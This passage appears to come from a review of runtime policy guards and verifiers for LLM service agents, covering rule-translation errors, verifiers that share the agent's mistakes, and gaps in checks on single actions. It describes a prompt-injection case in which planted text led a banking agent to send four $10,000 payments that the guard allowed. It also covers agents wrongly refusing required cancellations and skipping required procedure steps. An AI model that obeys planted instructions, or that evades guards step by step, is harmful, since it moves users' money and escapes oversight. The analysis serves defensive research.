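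NOMOS repairs or rejects such rules by comparing them with the list of tools and the inputs each tool accepts. In a separate extraction without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. But these checks don't show whether a working rule has the right meaning. For example, the phone company requires its agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The translated rule forbade the request while the bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

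Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. The replay flags a rule for a tool if it blocks at least 90% of the calls to that tool in such conversations, so it can miss a rule that is only partly wrong. It did not flag an airline rule that correctly stopped passengers with basic economy tickets from changing flights but also stopped them from changing cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows.

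### Verifiers that share the agent's mistakes

A comparison with the hand-written rules did not reveal that error either, because the rules contained the same mistake. Checks with a common origin can produce the same wrong result. In ToolGuard, the code and its tests come from the same reading of the policy. In VeriGuard, a language model writes the code, the tests and the contract, so a misunderstanding of the original request could affect all three.

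In their main tests, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide each used one model as both agent and verifier, so their gains did not come from a stronger model. But, as in GRACE, the verifier may share the agent's misreadings, and the agent does not always correct the verifier's mistakes. PolicyGuide reached the wrong outcome in 18 of 160 runs in the phone-company tests. In ten of those 18, the verifier had the agent transfer the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair.

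Using a different model doesn't guarantee accuracy. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes by the same clauses their fixed checker used, and the two disagreed on 77. Most disagreements were about how to interpret confirmation, but in 30 Claude was wrong about facts that the records settled. Four times it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. The fixed checker was wrong in three cases. Code is better suited to comparing dates and prices, and a language model to deciding whether a customer has agreed to something.

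### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Even correct checks on single actions can miss a violation. In one banking attack on the Llama agent, the user had only asked a question, but planted text led the agent to send four payments of $10,000. NOMOS allowed each payment because the user had paid the recipient before. To stop this, NOMOS would have to link each payment to a request for that particular payment, or keep a running total. It already does something similar with consent, requiring a new confirmation from the customer for each change.

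An agent can violate a procedure without making a forbidden change to the records. For example, when a customer's phone can't send picture messages, the phone company's manual requires the agent to make sure calls and mobile data work before trying other repairs. The customer carries out many of these steps on the phone, so the agent may never call a tool that a guard checks. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first wrong step. A verifier that runs only before changes to the records would miss a wrong instruction to the customer, and blocking a later change would not undo it. PolicyGuide runs more often, but not before every action, so it doesn't meet this condition either.

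ToolGuard has a related gap. It can block a cancellation that the policy forbids, but it can't prevent an agent from refusing one that the policy requires, because a refusal involves no tool call.

An agent can reach the correct result without following every required step. In a study by Kang and colleagues, two of the researchers wrote out the required order of steps for 40 phone company tasks, and the team checked four runs of each. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome in 142 of the 160 runs but followed every required step in only 90. With PolicyGuard, which checks only changes, it reached the right outcome in 88 runs and followed every step in 21, fewer than the 28 runs in which it followed every step with no guard.
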